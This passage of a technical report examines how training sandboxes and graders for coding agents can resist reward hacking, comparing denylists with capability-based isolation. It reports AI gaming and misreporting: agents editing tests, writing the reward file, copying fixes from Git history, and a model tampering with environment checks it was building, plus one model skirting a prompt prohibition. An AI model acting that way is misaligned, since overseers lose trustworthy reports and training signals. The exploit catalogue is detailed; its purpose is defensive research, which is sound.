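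Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried again with pysandbox. In Python, almost every object leads to every other. A program can start from an empty tuple, get its class, then the more general class above that, and then a list of all the classes derived from that general class. In Python 2, that list included the class for opening files. pysandbox hid the attributes that made such routes possible, but people kept finding other routes. It ended up with so many protections that ordinary operations, such as deleting a dictionary entry, no longer worked. In 2013, after about three years of work, Stinner declared the project broken by design and recommended running the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

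Both projects used allowlists as well as denylists, so their failure doesn't show that denylists in particular can't work. Both were weak because the guard ran in the same process as the untrusted code. A grader that imports the agent's module into pytest has the same weakness, and scanning the module beforehand doesn't remove it.

### Why training finds the gap

A gap that a human attacker would probably never stumble on can still matter in training, because of the number of attempts. Suppose an agent tries a particular unblocked exploit once in every 1,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task). The probability that it appears at least once in 8,000 rollouts is

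1 − 0.999^8000 ≈ 0.9997

or more than 99.9%. This assumes that every rollout has the same independent chance, which is a simplification, since many exploits work only on certain tasks.

For a large training run, 8,000 rollouts isn't many. Each training step in Xiaomi's runs used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, so an exploit that the agent tries once in 1,000 rollouts would appear about 25 times per step. Even one tried once in 100,000 rollouts would have a 99.9% chance of appearing within 30 steps.

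The training update depends on how much reward the exploit earns compared with the other attempts at the same task. As in the first section's example, an exploit that is the only success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65. Each of the other seven attempts gets about −0.38, so the update pushes towards the exploit about seven times as hard as it pushes away from each failure. An attempt that ran into the denylist and then failed gets the same −0.38 as one that honestly tried to fix the bug and failed. Unless the developers add a separate penalty, the model gets no specific signal that the blocked action was wrong, only that this version of it earned no reward.

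One appearance is still not enough for the habit to take hold. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested when it does, although with mathematics problems and language-model judges instead of code and test suites. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues predicted which of 14 such patterns a small model would exploit first by calculating each one's exposure:

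exposure = responses per step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

They recorded the predictions before training. Exploitation took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. It took hold only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often one of few successes and earned about 2.6 times the advantage it did on easy problems.

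The researchers then simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that had originally dominated. A different pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which hadn't been the dominant one, and the same pattern dominated as before. A developer who patches the grader's most obvious flaw may therefore be fixing one that the model wasn't going to exploit.

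These results also limit the argument from large numbers. The untrained model produced the patterns so rarely that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Without that addition, no exploit took hold within 300 training steps. In the main runs, no pattern took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. In three smaller follow-up runs, patterns that started at only 0.89 to 1.46 did take over, but only after another exploit had taken hold. At 256 responses per step, a one-in-1,000 exploit would have had an exposure of at most 0.26 and would probably not have taken hold. A denylist with gaps can therefore still work by making the remaining exploits rare enough. That margin probably shrinks in larger runs and with more skilful models that try a wider range of things.

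In actual coding tasks, Zarov and colleagues found that closing one route "often displaced the hack rather than removing it". After they removed later commits from the repositories in one environment, agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, agents had used the network in this way in 11 of the 19 attempts that received full reward.

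### Looking for gaps before training does

Developers can look for exploits before they train a model that might find them. Xiaomi did this for the MiMo-V2.6 models with what it calls a hack agent, whose only task was to cheat in the prepared environments.

Xiaomi had already cleaned up the environments by removing build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and later Git commits, emptying caches that might contain the fix, and isolating the containers from the network. It gave the hack agent examples of earlier exploits and told it to look for new ones too. The agent found many that the clean-up had missed and that Xiaomi had never seen in training. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, and it found more. Xiaomi repeated this for several rounds, until the agent couldn't find a working exploit in any environment.

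During the training that followed, the share of attempts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2%. This is a good result, but the clean-up wasn't the only cause, since Xiaomi also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. At 25,000 attempts per step, even a 1% rate would mean 250 hacks per step.

A search like this can only show that one agent found no exploits. A model in training may become better at finding them than the agent that screened its environments, which is presumably why Xiaomi kept auditing attempts throughout the run. Zarov and colleagues also report that the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch in 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks they used (about a fifth). It's unclear whether the hack agent screened those tasks and missed this simple leak, or never screened them.

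### Forbidding exploits in the prompt

A filter matches only the text it was written for, but a model that understands the instruction "don't cheat" could in theory apply it to exploits that nobody has listed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested how well this works.

They took the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and added a folder called admin/ to each, containing the reference solution and the grader's tests. A note in the folder explains what the files are for. Software in the sandbox records every time the agent opens one of them, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether it cheated. Five models attempted each task under five conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no warning. The others added progressively more specific instructions:

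- a general warning that the environment may contain a vulnerability, which the agent should avoid
- a warning about an information leak, without saying where it is
- an instruction not to access files with solutions or tests
- an instruction not to read the contents of admin/

The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Leak mentioned | Solution and test files forbidden | admin/ forbidden |
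|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers don't know which exploits they have overlooked. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate went up, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, the increase may be due to chance. So prompts have some effect on exploits they don't name, but far too little to rely on.

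Naming the exploit worked much better and nearly eliminated it in four models, but the wording still left gaps. GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts in admin/ without reading them, reasoning that "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run." Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rule against reading admin/ more often than the rule against using solutions and tests. If that difference holds up in larger samples, it would suggest that telling a model what it shouldn't obtain works better than telling it which locations to avoid.

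The benchmark can't measure displacement because it records only access to the planted files. A model that obeyed the instruction and then cheated in some other way would count as honest.

*AuraForge* reports less encouraging results for explicit prohibitions. Its developers ran 26 combinations of agents and models on coding tasks with the Git history and network access available, and the prompt forbade retrieving the reference solution. Agents retrieved and used it anyway in 16% of 5,174 runs, and in up to 40% for one model, mostly through Git history. The instruction may still have helped, since there was no comparison without it. The developers responded by deleting the history.

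All of these models had finished training. During training, an instruction in the prompt has a further weakness because the reward doesn't depend on it. An agent that ignores the instruction and passes the tests gets the same advantage of +2.65 as one that never received it, so the update would gradually teach the model to ignore such instructions.

### What denylists are good for

Most of the evidence so far concerns denylists used to block exploits. They are more useful for flagging possible exploits, because a flag can be wrong much more often than a block and still be worth having.

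Kim and colleagues used one in this way on FrogNano, a small coding model from Microsoft Research. They had the finished model attempt tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then used simple rules to search 2,499 attempts for suspicious commands, edits to tests and unsupported claims of success. The rules flagged 546 attempts but blocked nothing. A language model then reviewed each flagged attempt against a detailed guide and confirmed 31 as reward hacking, a precision of 5.7%. Most of the false alarms came from normal work, such as using Git to find out when a bug first appeared, downloading example data linked in the bug report, or adding a new test.

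If the same rules had blocked the actions they flagged, they would have interfered with about one attempt in five without a confirmed reason. As a first filter, they reduced the reviewer's workload by 78% and helped find real cases, including one where the submitted patch for a Django bug matched the published fix almost line for line. Kim and colleagues deliberately made the rules broad, so a list meant for blocking would be narrower and more precise, but it would also miss more hacks. Even the broad rules may have missed some, since nobody reviewed the 1,953 attempts they didn't flag.

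Denylists are also easy to apply and extend. The Qwen Team's blocker is a single rule that applies to every task, and a developer can add another in the middle of a training run without rebuilding thousands of containers. Removing access usually takes more care. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes another training system for software agents, which deletes later Git commits but keeps the older tags because some projects derive their version numbers from them and would otherwise fail to build.

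A denylist also leaves the task itself intact, which is sometimes the deciding reason to use one. Terminal-Bench includes tasks, such as repairing a Git repository or recovering a secret from its history, that even an honest agent couldn't complete without the history. IQuest's developers delete Git history from the Terminal-Bench tasks that don't need it and check the agent's commands in those that do.

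Finally, developers can use rules that record attempts to learn what their models are trying to do. Zarov and colleagues searched their logs every one to three days during training for signs of exploits, such as commands that read the grader's files or downloads from code-hosting sites. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, and they confirmed every finding in the original logs before acting on it. Over the whole run they made 305 fixes in 114 environments, and many of the fixes removed the access behind the exploit. They also rely on the logs where they know their other defences are incomplete. An agent could in theory replace several system tools at once so that they hide each other's changes, which the fingerprint check wouldn't detect. Zarov and colleagues haven't seen an agent do this, but they log the sandbox's commands outside the sandbox, and searching those logs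 for writes to system folders would reveal the attempt.

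## What does security research mean by a capability?

Researchers began working on ways to limit a program's access in the 1960s, when computers started running several people's programs at once and a fault in one could damage another user's data. Some looked for ways to give each program only the things it needed, instead of listing harmful actions.

### References that carry permission

Dennis and Van Horn described the basic design of capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). The supervisor, the part of the system that controls the rest, keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it, write to it or run it as code. It also records whether the computation owns the object. An owner may delete the object or let other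 computations use it.

The program uses a capability by giving its position in the list. If it tries to write to item 3, for example, the supervisor looks up what item 3 is. If the list has no entry for the billing records, the program can't write to them, because no number it could give refers to them. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the holder may use the object named on it. Unix and Linux do something similar when a program opens a file. The operating system returns a small number, called a file descriptor, which the program uses for all later reading and writing.

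Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, which they regarded as warnings rather than absolute rules. One, least privilege, is that every program should run with the least access its job requires. Another, complete mediation, is that the system should check every access to every object. A filter on an agent's tool calls doesn't achieve this, because it can inspect the command `python fix.py` but not the files that fix.py opens once it is running. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that checks on tool calls alone can leave gaps.

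The principle of fail-safe defaults is the policy that Ranum later called default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder favor it because a legitimate user soon runs into the problem if a designer forgets to allow something, but normal use may never reveal that a designer forgot to forbid something.

Training makes this difference more pronounced. If an output specification omits a file that honest solutions need, honest attempts fail and the pass rate drops. An exploit missing from a denylist raises the pass rate, which looks like learning. The missing file can also be hard to notice, because a task that nobody can pass looks much like one that is too hard.

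### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls his account of the incident "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff later modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and save them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. They gave it a "home files license" so that it could write there, which let it write to any file in SYSX.

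SYSX also contained (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write customers' output to SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. These repairs are all denylists, with the same problems as a list of forbidden Git commands.

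Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program state whether it was using its own access or the customer's. Some programs needed more than two such roles, and the call was hard to apply to things other than files. The rules for opening a file had meanwhile become so complicated that Hardy's last written version contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke working programs.

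Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that it has more authority than its client and the client gets it to misuse that authority. A grader with access to the reward file is in a similar position when it runs an agent's code.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability to those records to supply, so the compiler wouldn't need to inspect any file names.

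Hardy was an architect at Key Logic, which built the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he had a stake in this conclusion. But his argument doesn't depend on KeyKOS or on the details he changed.

### Access control lists

Tymshare's system, like Unix, used access control lists. Each resource has a list of who may use it. Mainstream operating systems still work this way, as Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) explains.

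*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities aren't equivalent, though textbooks often present them as two views of one table. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, so an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. According to the paper, this makes the two look equivalent because the table leaves out how programs refer to resources and how the entries change.

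Two ways of copying a file in Unix illustrate the difference. In `cp a.txt b.txt`, the cp program receives two names and opens the files itself, using all the access of the person who ran it. In `cat < a.txt > b.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes their descriptors to cat. cat would still work if it couldn't open any other file, whereas cp needs the right to open any file someone might name.

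Miller and colleagues call the access that cp relies on ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. The operating system grants or refuses each request based on who is running the program. This is how a customer who couldn't write to the billing records could still get the compiler to write to them by naming them. A capability combines a resource's name with access to it, so nobody can pass on one without the other.

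Access lists are also coarse. They usually name user accounts, because processes start and end too quickly for anyone to keep a list of them up to date. Two programs running under the same account therefore have the same access, so no access list can protect the reward file from a date parser that runs under the same account as the grading script.

Capabilities make confusion avoidable, but a careless program can still reintroduce it. Miller and colleagues compare such a program to someone who tries each key on a ring until one opens the door. That person may use a key that somebody provided for another purpose.

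### How a program acquires a capability

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), describes the object-capability model, which applies the same idea inside a programming language. A program consists of many small objects, each holding references to some of the others. These references are the object's capabilities, and it can affect the outside world only by sending messages along them.

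Suppose that object B wants access to object R. In this model, B can get it in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** B already had a reference to R when the system started.
- **Parenthood:** B created R.
- **Endowment:** The object that created B had a reference to R and gave it to B at creation.
- **Introduction:** An object that has references to both B and R sends B a reference to R.

It follows that if two groups of objects have no references to each other, no sequence of steps can connect them. Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". An object can introduce two others only if it has references to both, and no object in either group has references to both sides. A new object starts out connected only to its creator and to things the creator could already reach, so creating one can't join the groups either.

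The argument from connectivity holds whatever B does, including things nobody has thought of, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The developer only has to trace the references, which a computer can do quickly.

Boyton gives a machine-checked proof that an access-control model of seL4, a small capability-based operating-system kernel, can confine authority in this way. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) cites a corresponding theorem for programming languages by Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, and applies it to add-ons for AI agents. These proofs cover the references the model describes. Miller's analysis leaves out covert channels, such as signalling through the time an operation takes.

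The guarantee also fails if the language offers another route to the same things. Miller uses the term "magic names" for names that give code access to something its creator never supplied. Python has many of these. Any module can run `import os` to get functions that delete files and end processes, so a grader that loads the agent's module cannot withhold them. As with rexec and pysandbox, the limits have to come from outside the Python process.

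### Permission and authority

A program may be able to cause an effect that it has no permission to cause directly. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to the system's password file. Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks, so Bob can change the file through her. Miller calls this indirect power "authority". He notes that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different.

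Authority is harder to calculate because it depends on how other programs behave. Miller therefore compares three sets:

actual authority ⊆ bound from the graph and known behaviour ⊆ bound from the graph alone

The symbol ⊆ means that the set on its left is contained in the set on its right. Nobody can work out the actual authority in general. The graph alone gives an easy upper bound by assuming that every program will misuse whatever it can reach. Anything outside that bound is definitely safe, but the bound also rules out many harmless designs. Someone who understands how a few trusted programs behave can use the middle set, which is smaller and still safe.

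### Handing on weaker or temporary access

In its simplest form, a capability gives full and permanent access. To grant weaker access, a program can create an intermediary and give out a reference to that instead. This is called attenuation. An intermediary for a test folder might forward read requests and reject write requests. The agent could then read the tests but not change them, and nobody would have to list the ways of changing a file.

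Revocation uses the same trick. David Redell described it in 1974, and Miller calls the pattern a caretaker. Suppose the sandbox's control program wants an agent to lose access to the source folder when the agent phase ends:

1. The control program creates a forwarder, which passes requests to the folder, and a switch that turns the forwarder off.
2. It gives the agent the forwarder and keeps the switch.
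3. The agent works through the forwarder, and may share it with other processes that it starts.
4. When the agent phase ends, the control program flips the switch. The agent still has its reference, but the reference no longer leads anywhere.

The switch also cuts off every process that got its access from the agent, so a process the agent left running in the background could no longer change the source code during grading.

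Miller describes access to data, by contrast, as limited by knowledge rather than permission. If an agent has read the expected answer to a test, revoking its access to the test file doesn't take the answer away. Passwords and access tokens are information that also grants access. If a sandbox keeps a GitHub token in an environment variable, any process that can read the variable can use the token or pass it on.

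### The access graph of a shared container

The date-parsing task from earlier in the report shows how this works for a grader. When the agent and the grader share a container, and the agent has administrator rights, the access graph looks like this:

```
agent   -- read, write -->    source folder
agent   -- read, write -->    test folder
agent   -- replace -->        grader
agent   -- write -->          reward file
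grader  -- load and run -->   source folder
grader  -- read and run -->   test folder
grader  -- write -->          reward file
```

The agent can affect the reward directly, by changing the grader, or by changing something the grader loads. If a developer removes only the agent's direct permission to the reward file, the agent's authority is almost unchanged, because it can still affect the reward in the other two ways.

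A restricted design adds two nodes. A copier takes the date parser out of the agent's sandbox, and a separate parser process runs it. The operating system gives that process no access to the test folder or the reward file. The process can only receive a date from the grader and return text.

```
agent   -- read, write -->               source folder
copier  -- read the date parser -->      source folder
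copier  -- supply the code -->           parser process
grader  -- send a date, get text -->     parser process
grader  -- read -->                      test folder
grader  -- write -->                     reward file
```

The table follows the main exploits through both graphs.

| Exploit | Path in the shared container | Restricted design |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Agent → test folder → grader | No path |
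| Writing the reward | Agent → reward file | No path |
| Replacing a program the grader calls | Agent → grader | No path |
| Adding a conftest.py | Agent → source folder → grader | No path, because the copier takes only the date parser |
| Exiting with code 0 | Agent → source folder → grader | Ends only the parser process; the grader can count the missing answer as a failure |
| Returning an object that equals everything | Agent → source folder → grader | The object can't cross, because the grader receives text |
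| Special-casing known tests | Agent → source folder | Still works for any test the agent knows |
| Copying the fix from Git history | Agent → source folder | Still works if the history contains the fix |

The last two exploits survive because they rely on information, which the developer has to remove before the agent starts.

One path from the agent to the reward also remains, through the source folder, the copier, the parser process and the grader. No design can remove it, because a reward that didn't depend on the agent's code would be useless for training. The graph alone therefore implies that the agent can always influence the reward. Whether it can do so dishonestly depends on how the copier and the grader behave, which is Miller's middle bound. The restricted design makes that question manageable, because the developer has to examine only those two programs and the channels between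 them. In the shared container, the developer would have to consider everything the agent might do to every file the grader uses.

### Capabilities in real systems

Real systems follow the model to different degrees. Miller and colleagues compared several of them, and the table shows some of their results. The last column covers systems such as KeyKOS that they built or classed as purely capability-based.

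| Property | Unix file permissions | POSIX "capabilities" | Unix file descriptors | Pure capability systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a resource also gives access to it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program selects the access it uses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access passes only between connected programs | No | Yes, but access lists decide | Yes, but access lists decide | Yes |
| The system can control access to newly created resources | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

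seL4 is among the closest to the model. seL4's white paper describes its capabilities as access tokens that control which part of a system may use a particular resource, and contrasts this with Linux and Windows, whose ordinary access control is too coarse for least privilege.

*Capsicum*, from the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory, brings the idea to Unix-like systems by building on file descriptors. An ordinary Unix program can hold descriptors and still open any other file its account permits. Capsicum adds a capability mode that blocks access to global namespaces, such as the system-wide tree of file names. A program in this mode must use the descriptors it holds, each of which can have narrow rights, such as reading but not writing.

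WebAssembly's system interface (WASI) takes a similar approach. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside a sandbox, with no file access by default. The software that runs a program can give it access to particular directories when it starts, and the program opens files relative to those directories.

Linux uses "capabilities" in a different sense, for a fixed set of flags that divide up an administrator's powers. They come from the POSIX proposal in the table. One flag, CAP_CHOWN, lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. The flag doesn't refer to a particular file, and a process that has it doesn't need to select the flag to use it. A developer who removes every Linux capability from a container takes away some administrator powers, but the agent can still edit every file that its account may write to.

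Containers approximate the capability model by restricting what is available to the code inside them. If a developer leaves the graded tests out of a container or disconnects it from the network, code inside cannot reach them. But programs in the container still open files by name using the rights of their account, so ambient authority remains.

Miller suggests treating everything on an untrusted computer as a single object, as if all its parts were colluding. For a grader, this means treating every file and process in the agent's container as part of the agent, including the container's copy of pytest.

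### Objections to the model

The hardest practical problem is deciding what access a task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance, while an agent gets only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and should have no other access to the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access. They consider it an open research problem to work out automatically what access each request needs.

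Training is easier in one respect, because developers prepare the tasks in advance. Much of the policy is also the same for every task. No bug fix requires the agent to write to the reward file or edit the graded tests, so a developer can withhold that access without studying the bug. Access to packages, documentation and project history is harder to decide, because some tasks require these resources and others have answers that can be found in them.

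Some critics also say the theory's supporters have argued for it on overly favorable terms. Gutmann (2015), a security researcher, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that anyone can "demolish" myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that don't have to work in practice. In the same discussion, Jerry Leichter complained that Miller and colleagues answer criticisms by adding extensions to the capability model. Frantz (2015) replied to Leichter and conceded that the paper has "an overtone of annoyance".

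The complaint about extensions seems unfair in the case of revocation, because Redell's method predates the paper by almost thirty years and Miller and colleagues name systems that implemented it. Gutmann has a stronger point about practice, since mainstream operating systems never adopted the full model. Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

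Adoption has been slow partly because most existing software relies on ambient authority. Capsicum Linux (2015) describes adapting a program to run in capability mode. The programmer had to change functions that accepted a file name to accept an already open file instead, and had to delay some error messages so that the output stayed the same. This is manageable for one small tool, but a coding agent uses Git, compilers, package managers and the project's own scripts, all of which open files by name.

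New software can avoid the problem. In Zhao, Xu and colleagues' *LACUNA* (2026), the model writes each action as Scala code, which a compiler checks before it runs. With an optional extra check switched on, the code can use only the files, network connections and tools that the surrounding program gives it. Even a model that follows malicious instructions in a web page gains no further access. With a capable model, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on τ²-bench, a test of agents that use tools, about as many as an ordinary agent. That result suggests that agents can work well in this style when somebody has defined the tools for them, but it is weak evidence about whether they could repair an old Python project with the project's own tools.

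For those projects, developers can leave programs such as Git and pytest unchanged and run them in a sandbox that contains only the files they need, although every program in that sandbox then has the same access.

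## How is capability restriction built into a training sandbox?

A developer has to separate the agent, its code and the grader to give them different access. Most designs that restrict capabilities run the agent in one sandbox and the grader afterwards, preferably in another.

### The agent phase

Ideally, the agent works under an ordinary user account. With administrator rights, it could replace system programs, read other accounts' files and perhaps loosen the rules meant to restrict it. Some tasks seem to need those rights, for example to install a system library, but the developer can often install it beforehand.

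In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) installed the packages that a project would need at every stage, then disconnected the agent's container from the network entirely. Their benchmark draws on 140 Python projects and gives coding agents 20 requests in a row on the same project, each building on the agent's earlier code. The Qwen Team had considered disconnecting the network unreasonable in training because agents need to install packages and read documentation. Installing packages in advance meets the first need if the developer can predict which ones the agent will need, but it doesn't provide access to documentation.

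If the agent does need a network connection, the firewall rules must be somewhere it can't change them. Du and colleagues put their firewall in a privileged sidecar, a helper container that runs beside the agent's. A sidecar usually shares its network connection with the main container. On Linux, a process needs the administrator flag CAP_NET_ADMIN to change the firewall rules, so a developer can give that flag to the sidecar and withhold it from the agent's container. The agent's container must also lack the other powerful flags, because some of them, such as the one for loading code into the kernel, would let the agent get around the firewall. Du and colleagues also set the rules separately for each phase, so the grader can have different network access from the agent.

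The company Reflection describes a more flexible arrangement in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each sandbox has a network component that inspects outgoing packets and forwards only the traffic that the policy allows. It can also redirect package requests to an internal copy or snapshot of the package store. This could prevent the exploit described earlier, in which an agent fixing a bug in pytest installed a later release that contained the fix. If the snapshot is older than the fix, the agent can install whatever else it needs but can't get the fix by installing a newer release.

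The agent's sandbox should contain neither the graded tests nor the project's later history. Du and colleagues reduce the history to a single commit while the agent works, then restore the original where the grader needs it. Cuadron and Gupta keep the history up to the starting point, which takes more care because Git stores old objects even when no branch refers to them, and some can survive Git's own clean-up command. They therefore build a new object store containing only the permitted commits, instead of deleting the forbidden ones from the old store. They also reset the version numbers recorded in installed packages, which would otherwise reveal a future release, and remove caches, build products and credentials.

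*Maco-RL* reports that in one early training run, agents recovered existing code left in places such as build folders and package caches in 12.33% of attempts at its feature-building tasks. These attempts made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so they were about three and a half times as likely to earn one as the average attempt. Training on those tasks therefore reinforced a lot of copying.

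### What passes to the grader

Du and colleagues add the tests to the sandbox where the agent worked and run them there, rather than moving the agent's work elsewhere. Because the sandbox is the same one, they also have to revert any edits to the test paths, and a background process or a swapped library could in principle still affect the result. They mount the grading tools read-only, which protects the tools from ordinary edits but not the rest of the sandbox.

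Reflection at first ran the graders for its synthetic terminal tasks in the agent's environment. It found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and switched to separate environments. For repository tasks, Reflection applies the agent's patch in a separate environment, and *Maco-RL* does the same for its feature-building tasks.

*Multi-step SWE* copies the agent's whole workspace into a new container. Some of its tasks leave compiled files behind, and in all of them the grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code, because a compiled file could contain anything, including somebody else's finished program. But source folders can also hide finished programs. While testing their graders, the benchmark's developers submitted a "Protocol Buffers compiler" made of a small wrapper and a compressed copy of the official compiler, which the build unpacked, and it passed. The developers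 now scan every file the agent can write, including the contents of compressed files, for upstream code.

In Cuadron and Gupta's design, the grader receives only the project's .git folder, which holds the agent's commits, so an uncommitted conftest.py never reaches it. The folder can still contain Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, and replacement references, which make Git return one stored object when a program requests another. The grader rejects both. The agent can also commit a conftest.py, so the grader protects that filename, along with sitecustomize.py, .pth files and pytest's configuration.

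These last protections are denylists, and they are necessary because the transfer, whether a .git folder or a copied workspace, can carry any file in the project. If the output specification lists a single source file, a list of dangerous file names is unnecessary. Cuadron and Gupta couldn't specify the output that narrowly, because their requests may require changes almost anywhere in a project.

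### Why Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt their grader

Cuadron and Gupta's earlier set-up failed because of a model that was building the benchmark, rather than a model being tested on it. They had 397 environments. To check each one, they applied the developers' own 20 changes in order and accepted the environment only if the hidden tests passed at every stage. At first, 225 environments passed. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to repair the others by editing the Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container image. It got 167 more to pass, and they discarded the remaining five.

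An audit then found that some of the repairs had tampered with the check. A valid task needs tests that fail before the developers' change, and some images contained pytest hooks that turned a pass into a failure to fake this. Others hardcoded the names of hidden tests or contained packages that behaved differently when they encountered those names. In some, a wrapper around `git apply` handled the developers' patch differently from other patches.

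Cuadron and Gupta conclude that "The acceptance instrument had run inside the artifact it certified." GPT-5.6 Sol controlled the container, and programs in that container produced the result of the check. An environment builder therefore had the same access that the coding agent had in the previous section's shared container. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 environments that the audit flagged and moved the grader into its own container. They also dropped another 20 chains of requests that failed their first run with the separate grader.

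Developers now use models to build many of their training environments. Reflection's agents, for example, work out a project's dependencies and write the set-up and the grader. A model doing this is also working to pass a check, so it needs the same kind of separation from that check as an agent in training. Before accepting a repository task, Reflection runs it through the real submission and grading path in a separate environment.

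### The grading phase

Cuadron and Gupta's rebuilt grader works as follows:

1. It starts a new container from the original image and copies in the agent's .git folder.
2. It takes the graded tests from a part of the container that only the administrator account can read, and puts fresh copies in place.
3. It runs the tests and the agent's code under an unprivileged account, in a temporary copy of the project.
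4. A plugin inside pytest records each outcome in memory, so there is no report file for the agent's code to overwrite.
5. The grader compares the outcomes with the list of tests that should have run.

In the last step, only the literal outcome "passed" counts. A skipped, renamed, deleted or missing test is a failure, and if a run changes any protected file, every test fails. *Multi-step SWE* similarly gives a step zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading takes too long. These rules apply default deny to results. Code that exits early with code 0 can still stop the tests, but this no longer earns any credit.

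The drawback is that honest attempts also get zero when the environment breaks. Du and colleagues therefore exclude infrastructure failures from the update, but not the agent's own failures. They excluded 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent program. But an agent that crashes its own sandbox would have its attempt excluded and avoid the penalty for failing. One sensible compromise is to exclude failures that occur before the agent has run anything and to give zero for most failures after that.

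A second container alone doesn't protect the reward, because the grader has to run the submitted program inside it. *Multi-step SWE* found this by attacking early versions of its own graders. In a task to write a file server, a background process waited and then wrote a 1 to the reward file. In a Java task, a planted copy of the test-runner class reported that every test had passed. In a third task, the submitted program opened the file of expected outputs by its full path and passed 62 of 133 cases.

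The fixes for these attacks mostly removed access. The score is now sent through a channel that the agent's code can't write to, and only the administrator account can read the expected outputs. The grader also ends the agent's processes before it calculates the reward. In the Java task, the grader loads its own test runner ahead of any copy in the submission.

Cuadron and Gupta tested their grader with 20 deliberately dishonest submissions, including ones with hooks, edited tests and symbolic links, and all 20 scored zero. They also tried five legitimate submissions, which all got full marks. One was a correct solution accompanied by an uncommitted conftest.py, and another came from a container in which somebody had tampered with pytest. The grader uses its own copy of pytest, so the tampering had no effect and nobody had to decide whether it was innocent. A denylist would have required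 that decision, and it would sometimes penalize an honest agent for tidying up or debugging.

They also searched the records of 26,355 agent runs and found no confirmed case in which an agent had defeated the grader. This is encouraging, but their agents weren't in training and never learned whether a submission had passed. Training also gives rare exploits far more chances to appear. Reflection's main reinforcement-learning run, for example, produced more than 100 million attempts across all its tasks. Besides using separation, Reflection had a second model review submissions that passed the tests and set the reward to zero if it found a hack.

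### Restricting a single process

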